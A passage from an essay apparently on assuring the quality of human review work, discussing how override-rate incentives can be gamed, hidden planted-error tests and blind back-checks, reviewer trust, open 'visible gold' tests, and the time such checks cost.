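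Reviewers who could lose their job or bonus over a low override rate will probably raise it, whether or not they review any better. When monitoring increased, fewer US disability judges had very high allowance rates, but that fall alone doesn't show that the judges examined claims more carefully. If an unusual rate leads only to more back-checks, a careful reviewer has little to fear from it. A careless reviewer could still fake a normal rate to avoid the extra checks, so everyone's work also needs some random back-checks.

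Rewards can still be used. The Gujarat scheme, which greatly reduced false reporting, tied part of the auditors' pay to measurements made independently by other people. Paying reviewers based on blind back-checks would be much harder to game than paying them based on overrides or review time, provided there are enough back-checks and reviewers get credit for approving sound outputs as well as catching faults.

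### Does secret testing damage trust?

Reviewers may reasonably object that by testing them secretly, the organisation treats them as suspects and gives them extra work. It can largely answer the first objection by announcing the programme, explaining how it uses the results and keeping only the tests' timing and content secret. It can also let reviewers see and dispute their results, since some planted errors will be ambiguous.

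Some tests can be open, meaning that reviewers know they are being tested. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* compared common ways to improve the work of people who draw boxes around objects in images. The only one that raised quality was giving workers test questions they could see were tests, with regular feedback on accuracy. Open tests are useful for training, but they don't replace hidden ones because they can't measure how carefully someone works when no test is visible.

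Planting errors and back-checking decisions adds a modest amount of work. If someone reviews 500 items a month at five minutes each, planting errors at a rate of 1% adds 25 minutes, and back-checking 2% of their decisions takes a colleague another 50 minutes. Together that is 3% of the time spent on reviewing, plus the time needed to prepare the planted errors. Managers should lower quotas to match, so that reviewers don't have less time for real outputs.
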